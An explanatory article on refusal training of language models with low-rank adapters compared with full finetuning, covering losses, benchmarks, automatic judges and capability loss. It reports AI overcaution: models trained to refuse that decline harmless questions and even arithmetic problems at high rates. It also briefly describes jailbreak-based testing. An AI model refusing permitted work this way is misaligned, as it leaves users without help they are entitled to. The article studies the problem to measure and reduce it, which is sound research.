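# Training language models to refuse with low-rank adapters while keeping their general capabilities

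## What does it mean to train a model to decline, and how is success measured?

Refusal training is further training that teaches a language model to decline requests it should not fulfil, such as one for a plan to burgle an office. A developer can do it by full finetuning, which may change every weight of the model (every number it learned in its original training). Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, takes less computation. It freezes the original weights and learns a small added matrix, the product of two thin matrices, for selected layers. Together the added matrices form an adapter, which the developer can keep separate from the model or merge into it. Developers hope this small change will teach refusal without damaging what the model knows about chemistry, code or arithmetic. Researchers have tested this mostly on open models (those whose weights anyone can download) with about 1.5 to 14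 billion weights.

### From a policy to a loss

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, choosing each according to the probabilities it assigns to all possible next tokens. A chat model has had further training on conversations, so it continues a user's message with an answer. This habit of answering extends to harmful requests. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) tested Mistral-7B-Instruct, a chat model its makers had deliberately left unmoderated, on 200 plainly unsafe questions, and the model fully complied with 64% of them.

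Someone therefore has to decide which requests the model should decline and write that down as a policy. The right policy varies with the product. *Safety for Whom?* (López-Ávila, García-Ferrero et al., 2026) gives the example of a civics tutor and a public-sector assistant built on the same model. Each may need its own boundary within the topic of politics, so that it refuses to write targeted manipulation but still answers factual questions about the same election.

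The policy reaches the model through examples. Each example pairs a request with the response the developer wants, and supervised finetuning (SFT) trains the model to reproduce that response. For a request x and a target response with tokens y₁, y₂, y₃ and so on, the loss is

ℓ(x, y) = −[log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | x, y₁) + log p(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) + …]

where p is the probability the model currently gives to the next target token. If the model gives the first word of the refusal a probability of 0.01, that word adds about 4.6 to the loss; at 0.9 it adds about 0.1. Training nudges the weights, over many small steps, in whatever direction lowers the total. Nothing in the formula carries the reason for the refusal. The model gets only examples of requests that precede refusals, and has to generalise from those.

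A training set with nothing but refusals in it invites the wrong generalisation, so most developers add permitted requests with proper answers. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, write the combined objective with a single dial, α, between 0 and 1:

L = α × (sum of ℓ over harmful requests paired with refusals) + (1 − α) × (sum of ℓ over permitted requests paired with answers)

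At α = 1, the model trains only on refusals. Lower values give more weight to answering. Because both terms are sums, the balance also depends on the number of examples in each set.

Lowering α reduces refusals of harmless requests, but only partly. Xue and colleagues edited harmful training requests to make them harmless, so that a question about breaking into a filing cabinet became one about opening it legally. Before refusal training, a version of Llama 3 8B that had been modified to remove its refusals declined 3.6% of these edited requests. It declined all of them after training with α = 1 and 71% after training with α = 0.2.

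The same loss serves full finetuning and LoRA. What differs is which numbers may move to reduce it.

### What a good refusal looks like

The target response can include a reason and safer help as well as a refusal. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) sent 200 harmful prompts to 16 models and used GPT-5.5 to classify the replies, after checking its labels against human ones. The models declined 77% of the time, complied fully 17% of the time and complied in part 4% of the time (safety filters blocked most of the rest). They gave no reason in 23% of refusals, appealed to ethics, harm or the law in 70%, cited the provider's rules in 6% and cited their own inability in 1%. In 39% of refusals, they also provided some safer help, such as general information or a resource.

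Bare refusals occurred mostly in older models, including Llama-3.1-8B, where they made up 77% of refusals. Adapter researchers tend to use models of this size, so bare refusals may be the default behavior that a new adapter has to overwrite.

A model should decline some requests for reasons unrelated to harm. If a user asks for a summary of an attached report but attaches nothing, the model should say that the report is missing. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) treats such incomplete requests, and requests beyond the model's abilities, as kinds of non-compliance distinct from safety refusals.

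The strongest challenge to refusal as the default comes from OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025). The researchers asked o3, an OpenAI model with ordinary refusal training, for the current, battery and wiring needed to ignite a pyrotechnic charge from a distance. The model answered fully when the question was worded as a dry engineering problem, but refused outright when the same question was worded a little more suspiciously. It had learned to judge apparent intent, which a user can easily change by rewording the request.

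Their alternative judges the output. In a first, supervised stage the model learns to choose among three kinds of response: a direct answer, a "safe-completion" that stays at a high level and leaves out operational detail, and a refusal with a brief reason and a constructive alternative. A second stage uses reinforcement learning, which rewards the model's own sampled responses instead of having it copy targets. The reward is

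r = h × s

where s runs from 0 (a severe violation of the policy) to 1 (full compliance with it) and h, also from 0 to 1, is helpfulness. To take invented scores, a complete set of firing instructions might earn h = 1 and s = 0, for a reward of 0. A bare refusal might earn h = 0.1 and s = 1, for 0.1. A response that withholds the numbers but points to the relevant fire-safety standards might earn 0.6 × 1 = 0.6, and so training favours it.

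OpenAI compared two models that differed only in this part of their training. Human reviewers, who did not see the company's policy, rated 90% of the safe-completion model's responses safe, compared with 87% for the refusal-trained model. They found the safe-completion model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained model more helpful in 30%. On an automatic 1-to-4 scale, the safe-completion model scored more than a full point higher for helpfulness on malicious prompts, partly because the scale gives a hard refusal the lowest mark by definition. The human preference is stronger evidence of greater helpfulness, although OpenAI ran the comparison on its own models.

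OpenAI made its main change in the reinforcement learning stage, on models much stronger than those in most LoRA studies, so its results do not show that a small model with an adapter can learn the same judgement from supervised examples. But they show that a training set can include more than two kinds of response. A developer can also get the benefit while keeping explicit refusals. *ALTSTEER* (2026) leaves the refusal boundary unchanged and focuses on adding explanations and alternatives to the refusal.

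### The three measurements

Attack success rate is the share of harmful test requests, often disguised, that the model fulfils. A lower rate is safer. Over-refusal rate is the share of test requests that the policy permits but the model declines. Capability retention is how much of its earlier score on tests of knowledge, reasoning, coding and conversation the model keeps after the training. Researchers call a loss in reasoning the safety tax.

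An invented case shows why one number will not do. Take 100 harmful and 100 permitted requests, and three versions of a model.

| Version | Harmful requests fulfilled | Permitted requests refused | Correct decisions out of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before refusal training | 60 | 2 | 138 |
| Refuses everything | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| After careful refusal training | 5 | 8 | 187 |

The second version, which refuses everything, has an attack success rate of 0%, compared with 5% for the carefully trained third version. But it is useless, and it makes fewer correct decisions than the original model, which was not trained to refuse. Suppose the original model solved 50 of 100 maths problems. If the third version solves 48, it has kept 96% of the original score, while the second version solves none because it refuses them all.

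Real training runs come close to the middle row. López-Ávila and colleagues used LoRA to train Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, to refuse manipulative political requests. In their strongest configuration, the average rate of unsafe responses on three general harm tests fell from 26.26% to 0.14%, but the model also refused 74% of the safe questions in XSTest, up from 2%.

### Tests of attack success

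*HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) is a collection of 510 harmful behaviours, 400 in text and the rest involving images. Half of the text behaviours are plain requests. The others ask for copyrighted material or come with a passage of context, such as a profile of a voter whom the model is asked to mislead. A tester turns each behaviour into one or more prompts, often with an automated jailbreak (a method of disguising a forbidden request so that the model answers it), and lets the model write up to 512 tokens. A classifier then judges whether the response carries out the behaviour, and the attack success rate is the share of prompts for which it does. The fixed length matters because Mazeika and colleagues found that, with the simpler scoring of earlier papers, the number of tokens generated could change the rate by up to 30%.

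A yes-or-no verdict hides how useful a harmful response is. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, wrote and selected 313 forbidden prompts with checkable factual answers, and graded each response by

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

Here "refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, while the other two terms are ratings from 1 to 5 that the scorer rescales to between 0 and 1. A response rated 4 for specificity and 2 for persuasiveness gets (0.75 + 0.25) / 2 = 0.5. Rambling nonsense gets about 0, the same as a refusal.

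That is sensible for measuring danger but can be misleading for measuring refusal training, because a model can score low either by declining or by not knowing the answer. Finetuning that damages a small model's knowledge therefore improves its StrongREJECT score.

WildJailbreak, from *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024), is mainly a training set, with about 262,000 prompt-response pairs. Its requests are either harmful or permitted, and either direct or disguised, which gives four kinds. A separate test set has 2,000 disguised harmful requests and 250 disguised permitted ones, which look like jailbreaks but ask for nothing wrong. Few other safety tests include requests of this last kind.

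### Tests of over-refusal

XSTest has 250 safe questions that share vocabulary with its 200 unsafe ones. For example, it matches a safe question about how to kill a Python process (a running program) with an unsafe one about how to kill a person. The safe questions come in ten types, including figures of speech, video games, definitions and historical events. Röttger and colleagues read the responses by hand and separated full refusals from partial ones, in which the model objects but still answers. Llama 2 70B, with Meta's original system prompt, fully refused 38% of the safe questions and partly refused another 21.6%.

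XSTest was easier for later models, and by 2024 Llama 3 70B answered nearly all of its safe questions. Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024) gave this as a reason for building a larger and harder test in *OR-Bench*. They had a lightly moderated model write toxic requests and rewrite each one as harmless requests that might still provoke a refusal. A panel of three other models then voted on which rewrites were safe. The test has 80,000 of these prompts in ten categories, plus 600 toxic prompts to catch models that answer everything.

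Most researchers use the hard subset of about 1,000 prompts. Cui and colleagues included only prompts that at least three leading models had refused, so a 50% refusal rate on the subset does not mean that a model refuses ordinary users half the time. The subset is useful for ranking models, though it predicts user complaints poorly. Across 32 models, those that rejected a larger share of toxic prompts also tended to reject a larger share of harmless ones, with a rank correlation of 0.89.

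A good result on one of these tests does not guarantee a good result on another. In the WildJailbreak experiments, a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model was trained on general instructions plus different subsets of the safety data. When the safety data contained only harmful requests, the model refused 10% of XSTest's safe questions, hardly more than the 8.8% it refused after training on all four kinds of safety data. But it refused 54.4% of disguised permitted requests, compared with 1.6% after training on all four kinds, a problem that XSTest alone would not have revealed.

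### Tests of capability

Five tests are common in this literature. MMLU contains multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from law to anatomy. MATH-500 contains 500 competition mathematics problems. GPQA contains difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, written by specialists. In HumanEval, the model writes short Python functions that must pass automatic checks. In MT-Bench, another model grades two-turn conversations out of 10.

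MT-Bench and AlpacaEval measure different things, and refusal training can move their scores in different directions. Adding the WildJailbreak data to the Llama 2 model's training raised its MT-Bench score from 5.84 to 6.29 but lowered its win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of following instructions, from 75.9% to 74.6%. Reporting only one of these results would show only the gain or only the loss.

A model's capability score can also fall because of over-refusal. Xue and colleagues trained a Llama 3 model on harmful requests paired with refusals and about 22,000 ordinary instructions paired with answers. It then refused 95.75% of the problems in GSM-8K, a set of school arithmetic exercises. Judged by accuracy alone, the model would seem to have lost its ability to do arithmetic. A tester should read some of the failed answers before concluding that training has destroyed knowledge.

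### How automatic judges go wrong

Tens of thousands of responses are too many to read by hand, so nearly all these numbers depend on software that labels the responses. *Measuring What Matters* (2025) lists the usual ways to detect a refusal: searching for stock phrases, running a classifier trained for the job, or asking a general language model.

Phrase searches take little compute and are repeatable, but they can mistake other replies for refusals or miss real refusals. Röttger and colleagues' search counted GPT-4's reply about disposing of a dead hamster as a refusal because it opened with condolences. Missing real refusals is more common. For *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026), two people labelled 200 responses from 32 models, and a list of 31 phrases missed 41 of the 94 refusals they found, mostly ones with indirect wording. A trained refusal classifier caught about 93%.

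At that miss rate, the phrase list would recognise about 54 of the 95 refusals that the carefully trained model gave to harmful requests in the invented case. The tester would report an attack success rate of 46% instead of the true 5%, and over-refusal of 4% or 5% instead of 8%. The size of the error depends on the model's wording, so a phrase list favours training sets whose refusals all start with the same apology. Xue and colleagues use phrase lists for both measurements, which is a reason to trust the large differences they report more than the small ones.

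Trained classifiers do better than phrase matching on clear cases. Joad and colleagues compared the classifier WildGuard with human labels on XSTest responses. Where the humans agreed with each other, WildGuard matched their labels 96.3% of the time, against 90% for phrase matching. Across all responses, WildGuard's agreement dropped to 89.5%. Some of the hard cases were clarifying questions. For example, a model asked where to take a friend for dinner responded by asking what food the friend liked, and WildGuard marked that as a refusal. A model that has properly learned to say what information is missing could get a lower score for doing so.

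Guard models are unsuitable for measuring over-refusal because they label content as safe or unsafe, and a refusal to explain how to kill a Python process is safe. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) makes this point about LlamaGuard-3, a widely used guard model from Meta. It reports that on finetuned versions of Google's Gemma, LlamaGuard-3 usually understated over-refusal compared with phrase matching.

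Methods for judging harm also make mistakes. Souly and colleagues collected human ratings of 1,361 responses and found that phrase matching overstated harm by 0.48 on a scale from 0 to 1, because it counts every response that doesn't refuse as harmful. HarmBench's classifier and their own scorer, StrongREJECT, were both within about 0.01 of the human ratings on average. Souly and colleagues were testing their own scorer, but an independent comparison mostly supports their findings. In *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, Mu (2026) tested six judges on two sets of human-labelled responses. StrongREJECT matched the human labels 89.5% of the time on one set and 93% on the other, and HarmBench scored slightly lower. JADES, which splits a harmful question into weighted parts and scores each, ranked first on both sets, though its creators had built one of them. A judge that gives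 a single overall verdict did worse. On the set without outright refusals, more than a third of the attacks it classified as successful had failed according to the human labels.

An automatic judge can mistake a safe completion for an unsafe response. In *SARSteer* (2025), a paper on models that take audio input, humans checked the judge's labels on 500 responses and found that it had wrongly marked 43 as unsafe and missed only 3 unsafe ones. All 43 began with a clear refusal and went on to harmless related material, such as prevention advice or a legitimate alternative. This judge's errors therefore make a model that offers safe help after refusing look more dangerous than one that only refuses.

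Changes of style can also cause a judge to make errors. Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thy Judge*, found that restyling the same responses could add as much as 0.24 to the share of harmful ones that a judge missed. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports that judges performed close to random guessing on the outputs of some attacked models. If an adapter and a fully finetuned model phrase things differently, part of the measured gap between them may come from the judge's errors. The obvious remedy, though tedious, is to hand-label a sample of responses from each model.

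Labeling by hand is harder to avoid when the policy is unusual. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) finds that language models are generally poor at spotting unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance, and better at spotting explicit harms such as violence. Giving the judge the right policy does not reliably help. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) reports that judges largely apply their own standard of safety even when instructed to use another. The developer of the civics tutor would probably have to label political requests by hand to learn whether the tutor refuses the right ones.

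## How does a low-rank adapter change a model, and how does that differ from full finetuning?

LoRA needs much less memory than full finetuning because it trains only the adapter. Researchers disagree about whether it also does less damage to the model's other skills, partly because they have compared the two methods in different ways.

### The added matrix

Most of a language model's weights sit in large matrices. A layer takes in a list of numbers x, multiplies it by its matrix W and passes on the result. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed freezing W and training an addition to it:

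W′ = W + (α/r) × BA

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, B has 4,096 rows and r columns, and A has r rows and 4,096 columns. Their product is then the same size as W. The developer chooses the rank r and also α, a constant that sets the strength of the update. (This α has nothing to do with the α that balances refusals against answers in Xue and colleagues' loss.)

At rank 1, A is a single row and B a single column. The adapter multiplies the input by the row to get one number, multiplies the column by that number, and adds the result to the layer's output. Suppose a layer has three inputs and three outputs, with A = (1, 0, 3), B = (0, 5, 0) and α/r = 1. The input (2, 1, 0) gives 2 × 1 + 1 × 0 + 0 × 3 = 2, so the adapter adds (0, 10, 0) to the output. The input (0, 1, 0) gives 0, so the layer's output doesn't change. A rank-1 adapter can therefore respond to only one pattern in the input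 and change the output along only one line, while a rank-8 adapter can use up to eight of each.

The number of trainable weights for this matrix is r × (4,096 + 4,096).

| Training method | Trainable weights | Share of the full matrix |
|---|---|---|
| Full finetuning | 16,777,216 | 100% |
| LoRA, rank 1 | 8,192 | 0.05% |
| LoRA, rank 8 | 65,536 | 0.39% |
| LoRA, rank 256 | 2,097,152 | 12.5% |
| LoRA, rank 2,048 | 16,777,216 | 100% |

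Before training, the software fills A with small random numbers and B with zeros. The product BA is then zero, so the model starts out behaving exactly like the original. If both matrices started at zero, neither would ever change, because the gradient for each is multiplied by the other.

### Where adapters go and how to remove them

Each layer of a transformer, the standard design for language models, has an attention block and a feedforward block, or MLP. The attention block moves information between tokens and has four main matrices, called query, key, value and output. The MLP processes each token separately and holds most of the weights. Hu and colleagues put adapters only in the attention block, for simplicity. On GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, a rank-4 adapter on the query and value matrices took up 35 megabytes, compared with 350 gigabytes for a fully finetuned copy of the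 model.

Adapting two matrices per layer can be too few. *QLoRA* (Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues, 2023) reports that a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, finetuned to follow instructions, needed adapters on all the linear layers (in effect, every large matrix in both blocks) to match full finetuning. Hugging Face's *PEFT documentation*, the guide to a widely used adapter library, lists query and value as the default and "all-linear" as an option. An experimenter who accepts the default may therefore be testing a weak version of LoRA.

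After training, the developer can compute W′ once and store it in place of W. The merged model runs as fast as the original, and subtracting the update recovers W, apart from rounding errors. Alternatively, the developer can keep the adapter separate and turn it off to fully restore the original model. Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation* shows how to load several adapters onto one model, choose between them, and turn them off.

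A low-rank adapter can weaken a model's general capabilities even though the original weights stay frozen. While the adapter is on, the model adds its output to the frozen layer's output on every request, including requests about chemistry or arithmetic. If the refusal training is stored in the adapter, the model loses that training when someone turns the adapter off.

LoRA saves memory mainly because it trains far fewer weights than full finetuning, and the training software stores extra running averages for each weight it trains. Hu and colleagues used it to cut the memory needed to finetune GPT-3 from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes. QLoRA saves more by storing each frozen weight in 4 bits instead of 16. It converts the weights back for each calculation and keeps the adapter in 16 bits. Dettmers and colleagues used QLoRA to finetune a 65-billion-parameter model on a single 48-gigabyte graphics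 processor. Ordinary full finetuning would have needed more than 780 gigabytes.

### Learning less and forgetting less

In the best-known comparison of the two methods, *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (2024), Biderman, Portes and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B, a Meta model from 2023, on Python code and on maths. For each subject, they tried both continued training on up to 20 billion tokens of raw text and finetuning on questions with answers (73 million tokens for code, 103 million for maths). They measured learning with HumanEval for code and GSM-8K for maths. They measured forgetting with the average score on three multiple-choice tests of older skills: HellaSwag (how an everyday scene continues), WinoGrande (what a pronoun refers to) and ARC-Challenge (school science).

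After training on raw code, the fully finetuned model scored higher on HumanEval than the model with a rank-256 adapter (26.3% versus 22.4%), but lower on the older skills (54.5% versus 61.7%).

When models were trained on questions paired with answers, the results depended on the adapter's rank. After four passes through the code data, adapters of rank 16, 64 and 256 scored 35.8%, 41.7% and 49.8% on HumanEval. Full finetuning scored 49.7% and forgot more than the rank-256 adapter. In maths, a rank-256 adapter learned nearly as much as full finetuning (63.4% against 64.2% on GSM-8K) but also forgot nearly as much. After 16 passes, it scored 56.7% on older skills, against 55.9% for full finetuning. Biderman and colleagues concluded that LoRA seemed to offer the better trade-off for code and full finetuning the better one for maths.

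They also trained models on a mixture of conversations and varied tasks, which resembles refusal data more closely than billions of tokens of code do. With this mixture, even low-rank adapters matched full finetuning on MT-Bench, GSM-8K and MMLU.

### When an adapter learns as much

*LoRA Without Regret* (2025), from the AI lab Thinking Machines, explains much of why LoRA "learns less". The lab trained Llama 3 and Qwen3 models on instruction-following and reasoning examples, with ranks from 1 to 512, and searched for the best learning rate (the size of each training step) separately for every set-up. High-rank adapters improved at almost the same pace as full finetuning. Lower-rank adapters kept up for a while and then fell behind, sooner at lower ranks.

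Thinking Machines attributes this to capacity. Earlier experiments suggest that a network can store about 2 bits per weight, and memorising a typical training text takes at most about 1 bit per token. A rank-256 adapter on all layers of Llama-3.1-8B has about 700 million weights, so it could store roughly 1.4 billion bits. Biderman and colleagues' 103 million tokens of maths questions would fit in an adapter of that size, but their 20 billion tokens of raw code would not. A hypothetical refusal set of 5,000 responses with 100 tokens each would take at most about half a million bits, which would fit even in a rank-1 adapter for the same model, with its 3 million weights.

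The estimate is crude. By the same arithmetic, a rank-16 adapter could store about 88 million bits, which should be enough for the 73 million tokens of code questions, yet Biderman and colleagues' rank-16 adapter did much worse than full finetuning. Thinking Machines says it cannot yet accurately predict when an adapter will reach its capacity.

An adapter's placement also matters, not just its capacity. On Llama-3.1-8B, a rank-256 adapter on attention alone did worse than a rank-128 adapter on the MLP alone, although each had about 250 million weights. Very large batches (many examples per training step) hurt LoRA more than full finetuning, and raising the rank did not help. But both methods did best with small batches, so this may matter little in practice.

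The learning rate is the easiest setting to get wrong. Across 14 Llama and Qwen models, the best rate for LoRA was about ten times the best rate for full finetuning. For very short runs, of perhaps 100 steps or fewer, Thinking Machines suggests about 15 times, based on less evidence. The multiple is higher for short runs because B starts at zero, so changes to A have almost no effect until B has grown. Someone who copies the learning rate from a full finetuning run will probably undertrain the adapter, which will make it look good at preserving old skills.

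Researchers disagree about how to set α. Thinking Machines fixed it at 32 for every rank and found nothing better. Biderman and colleagues recommend α = 2r. When they trained a rank-256 adapter on code questions, α = 512 did much better than 256 or 32 at every learning rate they tried.

An adapter that learns as much per example as full finetuning should need less computation. For an N × N weight matrix W, full finetuning takes about 3N² multiplications per token: N² to compute the output, N² to send the error back to earlier layers and N² to work out how W should change. LoRA skips the last of these and adds about 6Nr for the adapter. With N = 4,096 and r = 8, LoRA takes 33.8 million multiplications, 67% of the 50.3 million that full finetuning takes. This may not shorten training in practice. Biderman and colleagues found that standard implementations of LoRA tended to train more slowly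 than full finetuning at the same batch size.

Thinking Machines measured how well the models learned the new material, but not what they forgot. Its results make LoRA a credible substitute for full finetuning on small datasets, but they don't show whether LoRA causes less forgetting.

### What each method leaves in the weights

Two models can score the same on a new task and still differ internally. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning: An Illusion of Equivalence* (Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues, 2024; NeurIPS 2025) compares weight matrices before and after training using singular value decomposition, which breaks a matrix into directions and gives each a strength. The strongest directions have the most influence on what the layer does.

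Full finetuning mostly made small adjustments to the directions that were already strong. LoRA often added new ones, which Shuttleworth and colleagues call intruder dimensions. A direction y in the trained matrix counts as an intruder if

cos(y, xᵢ) < ε for every direction xᵢ in the original matrix

where the cosine is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, and ε is a chosen threshold. It may seem odd that a direction can be unlike all the old ones when the old ones span the whole space. But a direction that is an even blend of 4,096 perpendicular ones has a cosine of only 1/64 with each.

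In Llama-2-7B, they found intruders in adapters with ranks up to 256 but none at rank 2,048, where LoRA has as many trainable weights as full finetuning of a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix. Fully finetuned models almost never had intruders among their ten strongest directions.

The intruders cause forgetting. In a rank-256 adapter trained on maths, Shuttleworth and colleagues reduced the strongest intruder in each matrix to 30% of its strength. This removed a third of the forgetting and lowered accuracy on the maths test by only 0.1%. By contrast, weakening an original direction of similar strength made forgetting worse.

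Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *The Intruder Threshold*, worked out when an intruder should appear. Suppose a developer multiplies the trained adapter by a dial s, where s = 1 is its normal strength. For each layer, the intruder should appear at about

s* = θ / ((α/r) × σ)

where σ is the strength of the strongest direction in BA and θ is a threshold calculated from the original matrix W. With invented values of θ = 6, α/r = 2 and σ = 2, s* is 1.5, so the adapter is safe at normal strength. If longer training doubles σ to 4, s* falls to 0.75 and the layer has an intruder. Full finetuning avoids this because it spreads its changes over a great many directions, none of which is strong enough to cross the threshold.

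The formula's prediction fell within a factor of two of the measured value on 82% of layers, but guessing each adapter's median measured value for all its layers does equally well. The formula's advantages are that it needs no trial runs at different strengths and that it identifies the layers most at risk. Xie and Alanwar used it to limit the update layer by layer, which cut forgetting by 62% on the most fragile model without hurting performance on the new task.

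They also found that adapters disrupt some base models much more than others. With rank-256 adapters, intruders appeared in 91% of the layers of Mistral-7B, in 8% to 17% of the layers of the Qwen and Llama models, and in none of the layers of OLMo-2-7B. Doubling the strength of the Mistral adapter raised the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts ordinary text, from 9.7 to 9,092. A training recipe that preserves one model's abilities may therefore badly damage another's.

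The two methods may also learn different features from the same examples. *On the Simplicity-Similarity Tradeoff of LoRA and Full Fine-Tuning* reports that LoRA favours features that were already common in the original training data, while full finetuning favours simple features.

### Comparing forgetting at equal success

A model that barely changes during training will forget little but also learn little, so less forgetting may be partly due to less learning. Suppose two training runs end with these invented scores.

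| Model | New task | Old tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 20% | 70% |
| LoRA, end of training | 50% | 66% |
| Full finetuning, end of training | 60% | 60% |
| Full finetuning, stopped early | 50% | 67% |

A fair test compares LoRA and full finetuning at equal success on the new task. When both score 50% on it, full finetuning has lost three points on the old tasks and LoRA has lost four, although LoRA appears to have protected the old tasks better when the two are compared at the end of training.

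*Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports results for BERT, a small language model from 2018, after training on several tasks in turn. Average forgetting was 0.6% with LoRA and 19.9% with full finetuning. Yet the fully finetuned model had higher average accuracy across the tasks at the end, 64.5% against 59.5%, so less forgetting did not make the LoRA model better overall.

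Some experiments compare the two methods at equal performance on the new task, and their results disagree. Shuttleworth and colleagues trained RoBERTa, another small model, to equal accuracy on six tasks and found that LoRA forgot less, so underfitting can't be the whole explanation in their case. But when they raised the learning rate, LoRA gained more intruders and forgot more than full finetuning, with no matching gain in accuracy. *Collaborative Parameter Learning* (2026) reports almost no difference on a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. On MMLU, the model learned 168 new answers with each method, and it lost 188 old ones with full finetuning and 176 with LoRA. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, it lost slightly more with LoRA.

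The most thorough test favours full finetuning. In *Optimizer-Model Consistency*, Liu, Wang and Zhang (2026) trained GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019, and Llama-2-7B at many learning rates, saved copies during training, and plotted learning against forgetting for each copy. For every LoRA copy of GPT-2, there was a fully finetuned one that had learned at least as much and forgotten less. The overall result was the same for Llama-2-7B. This held when full finetuning used the same optimizer (the rule that turns the training signal into weight changes) as the model's original training.

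Liu and colleagues attribute the 2024 result to Biderman and colleagues' use of only the learning rate that was best for learning. They got the same pattern when they used only that rate. With a lower rate, full finetuning also learns less and forgets less. However, their Llama-2-7B experiment covered only maths, where Biderman and colleagues had already found that full finetuning had the better trade-off. They tested code only on GPT-2, so LoRA's advantage on code at the 7-billion-parameter scale has not been tested in the same way.

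LoRA can also learn less than full finetuning while forgetting more. This happened in *Teaching LLMs Brazilian Healthcare* (2026), which trained a Qwen2.5 model on clinical guidelines and measured forgetting on five unrelated tests. The gap in forgetting was widest on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, where LoRA lost 11.1 points in one version of the experiment and 14.1 in another.

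These results do not support a general rule that adapters protect old skills. Low rank limits how much a model can change, but so do lowering the learning rate and stopping training earlier, which are also possible with full finetuning.

To compare how well adapters and full finetuning preserve capabilities after refusal training, the resulting models should have similar attack success rates and similar rates of over-refusal. If an adapter leaves the attack success rate at 20% and full finetuning lowers it to 5%, the adapter may keep more of the model's maths ability only because it changed refusal behaviour less. Over-refusal can also lower capability scores. The practical way to match the models is to train with each method at several learning rates, save checkpoints during training, and compare capability only between checkpoints with similar refusal behaviour.

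### Reducing forgetting within LoRA

Switching from LoRA to a newer type of adapter may not reduce forgetting. *Are Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning Methods Really Different?* (2026) compares LoRA with five other adapter methods and reports that LoRA had the lowest average forgetting in 9 of 12 settings. In one of the three exceptions, a small adapter on a Qwen model, the learning rate that gave the best score on the new task was unusually high, and LoRA had the most forgetting.

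Another option is to discourage harmful changes during training. Sliwa, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Forgetting in Low-Rank Adaptation*, call their version LaLoRA. Before training, they run a small sample of old-skill data through the model and estimate how sensitive its predictions are to each adapter weight. Then they add a penalty to the loss:

L = new-task loss + λ × sum of Fᵢ × (θᵢ − θᵢ⁰)²

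Here θᵢ is an adapter weight, θᵢ⁰ is its starting value, Fᵢ is its estimated importance to the old skills, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Weights that matter little to the old skills can change freely.

Sliwa and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B on GSM-8K with rank-16 adapters and measured forgetting with the same three tests that Biderman and colleagues used. They also tried a simpler penalty that treats all weights as equally important.

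| Method | Old skills | GSM-8K |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary LoRA | 60.9% | 24.8% |
| LaLoRA, set to protect old skills | 64.9% | 24.0% |
| LaLoRA, set to favour learning | 63.5% | 25.3% |
| Equal penalty, set to protect old skills | 65.7% | 18.4% |
| Equal penalty, set to favour learning | 63.3% | 24.8% |

The strong equal penalty preserved old skills best, but it also lowered the maths score by a quarter. Among the versions that learned about as much as ordinary LoRA, LaLoRA kept the most of the old skills. It beat the milder equal penalty by at most 1.6 points, so most of the benefit seems to come from having any penalty on weight changes at all.

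Sliwa and colleagues drew the old-skill sample from the same three datasets they used for testing, which could make LaLoRA look better than it is. To check this, they drew the sample from one dataset at a time. LaLoRA still reduced forgetting on all three tests when the sample came only from WinoGrande or only from ARC-Challenge.

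## Do adapters preserve capabilities better than full finetuning when a model learns to refuse?

In the experiments published so far, adapters usually preserve capabilities better than full finetuning. When the training data contains only refusals, full finetuning tends to cut reasoning and knowledge scores sharply, while an adapter trained on the same data keeps most of the model's original performance. It is less clear that low rank is the cause. Several researchers ran full finetuning at a learning rate that may have been too high, and some of the lost points came from the model refusing exam questions rather than forgetting the answers.

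### The safety tax

Reasoning models get extra training on worked solutions so that they write a long chain of thought before they answer. This training tends to undo some of their earlier safety training. *Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) measured how much capability these models lose when they are trained to be safe again.

Their main model was s1.1-32B, which other researchers had made from a chat model, Qwen-32B-instruct. They built DirectRefusal, a dataset of 1,000 harmful requests, each paired with the same one-line thought, "I should not answer this question!", and a refusal. For comparison, they took 1,000 examples from SafeChain, whose responses reason at length before replying to a harmful request. They used full finetuning for five epochs (passes through the data), then counted harmful answers to 1,000 questions from BeaverTails, a collection of harmful prompts.

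| Model | AIME 2024 | GPQA | MATH-500 | Average | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original chat model | 16.7% | 40.4% | 65.2% | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training (s1.1-32B) | 40.0% | 58.6% | 91.6% | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| s1.1-32B after DirectRefusal | 13.3% | 35.4% | 48.8% | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| s1.1-32B after SafeChain | 30.0% | 51.5% | 87.4% | 56.3% | 30.8% |

Ten minutes of training on DirectRefusal, using eight H200 processors, almost eliminated harmful answers. But the model's average reasoning score fell by nearly half, leaving it worse at reasoning than the chat model it came from. On 30 problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, it went from 12 correct answers to 4. Training on SafeChain lowered the average reasoning score by only 7 points, but the model still gave harmful answers to 31% of the questions.

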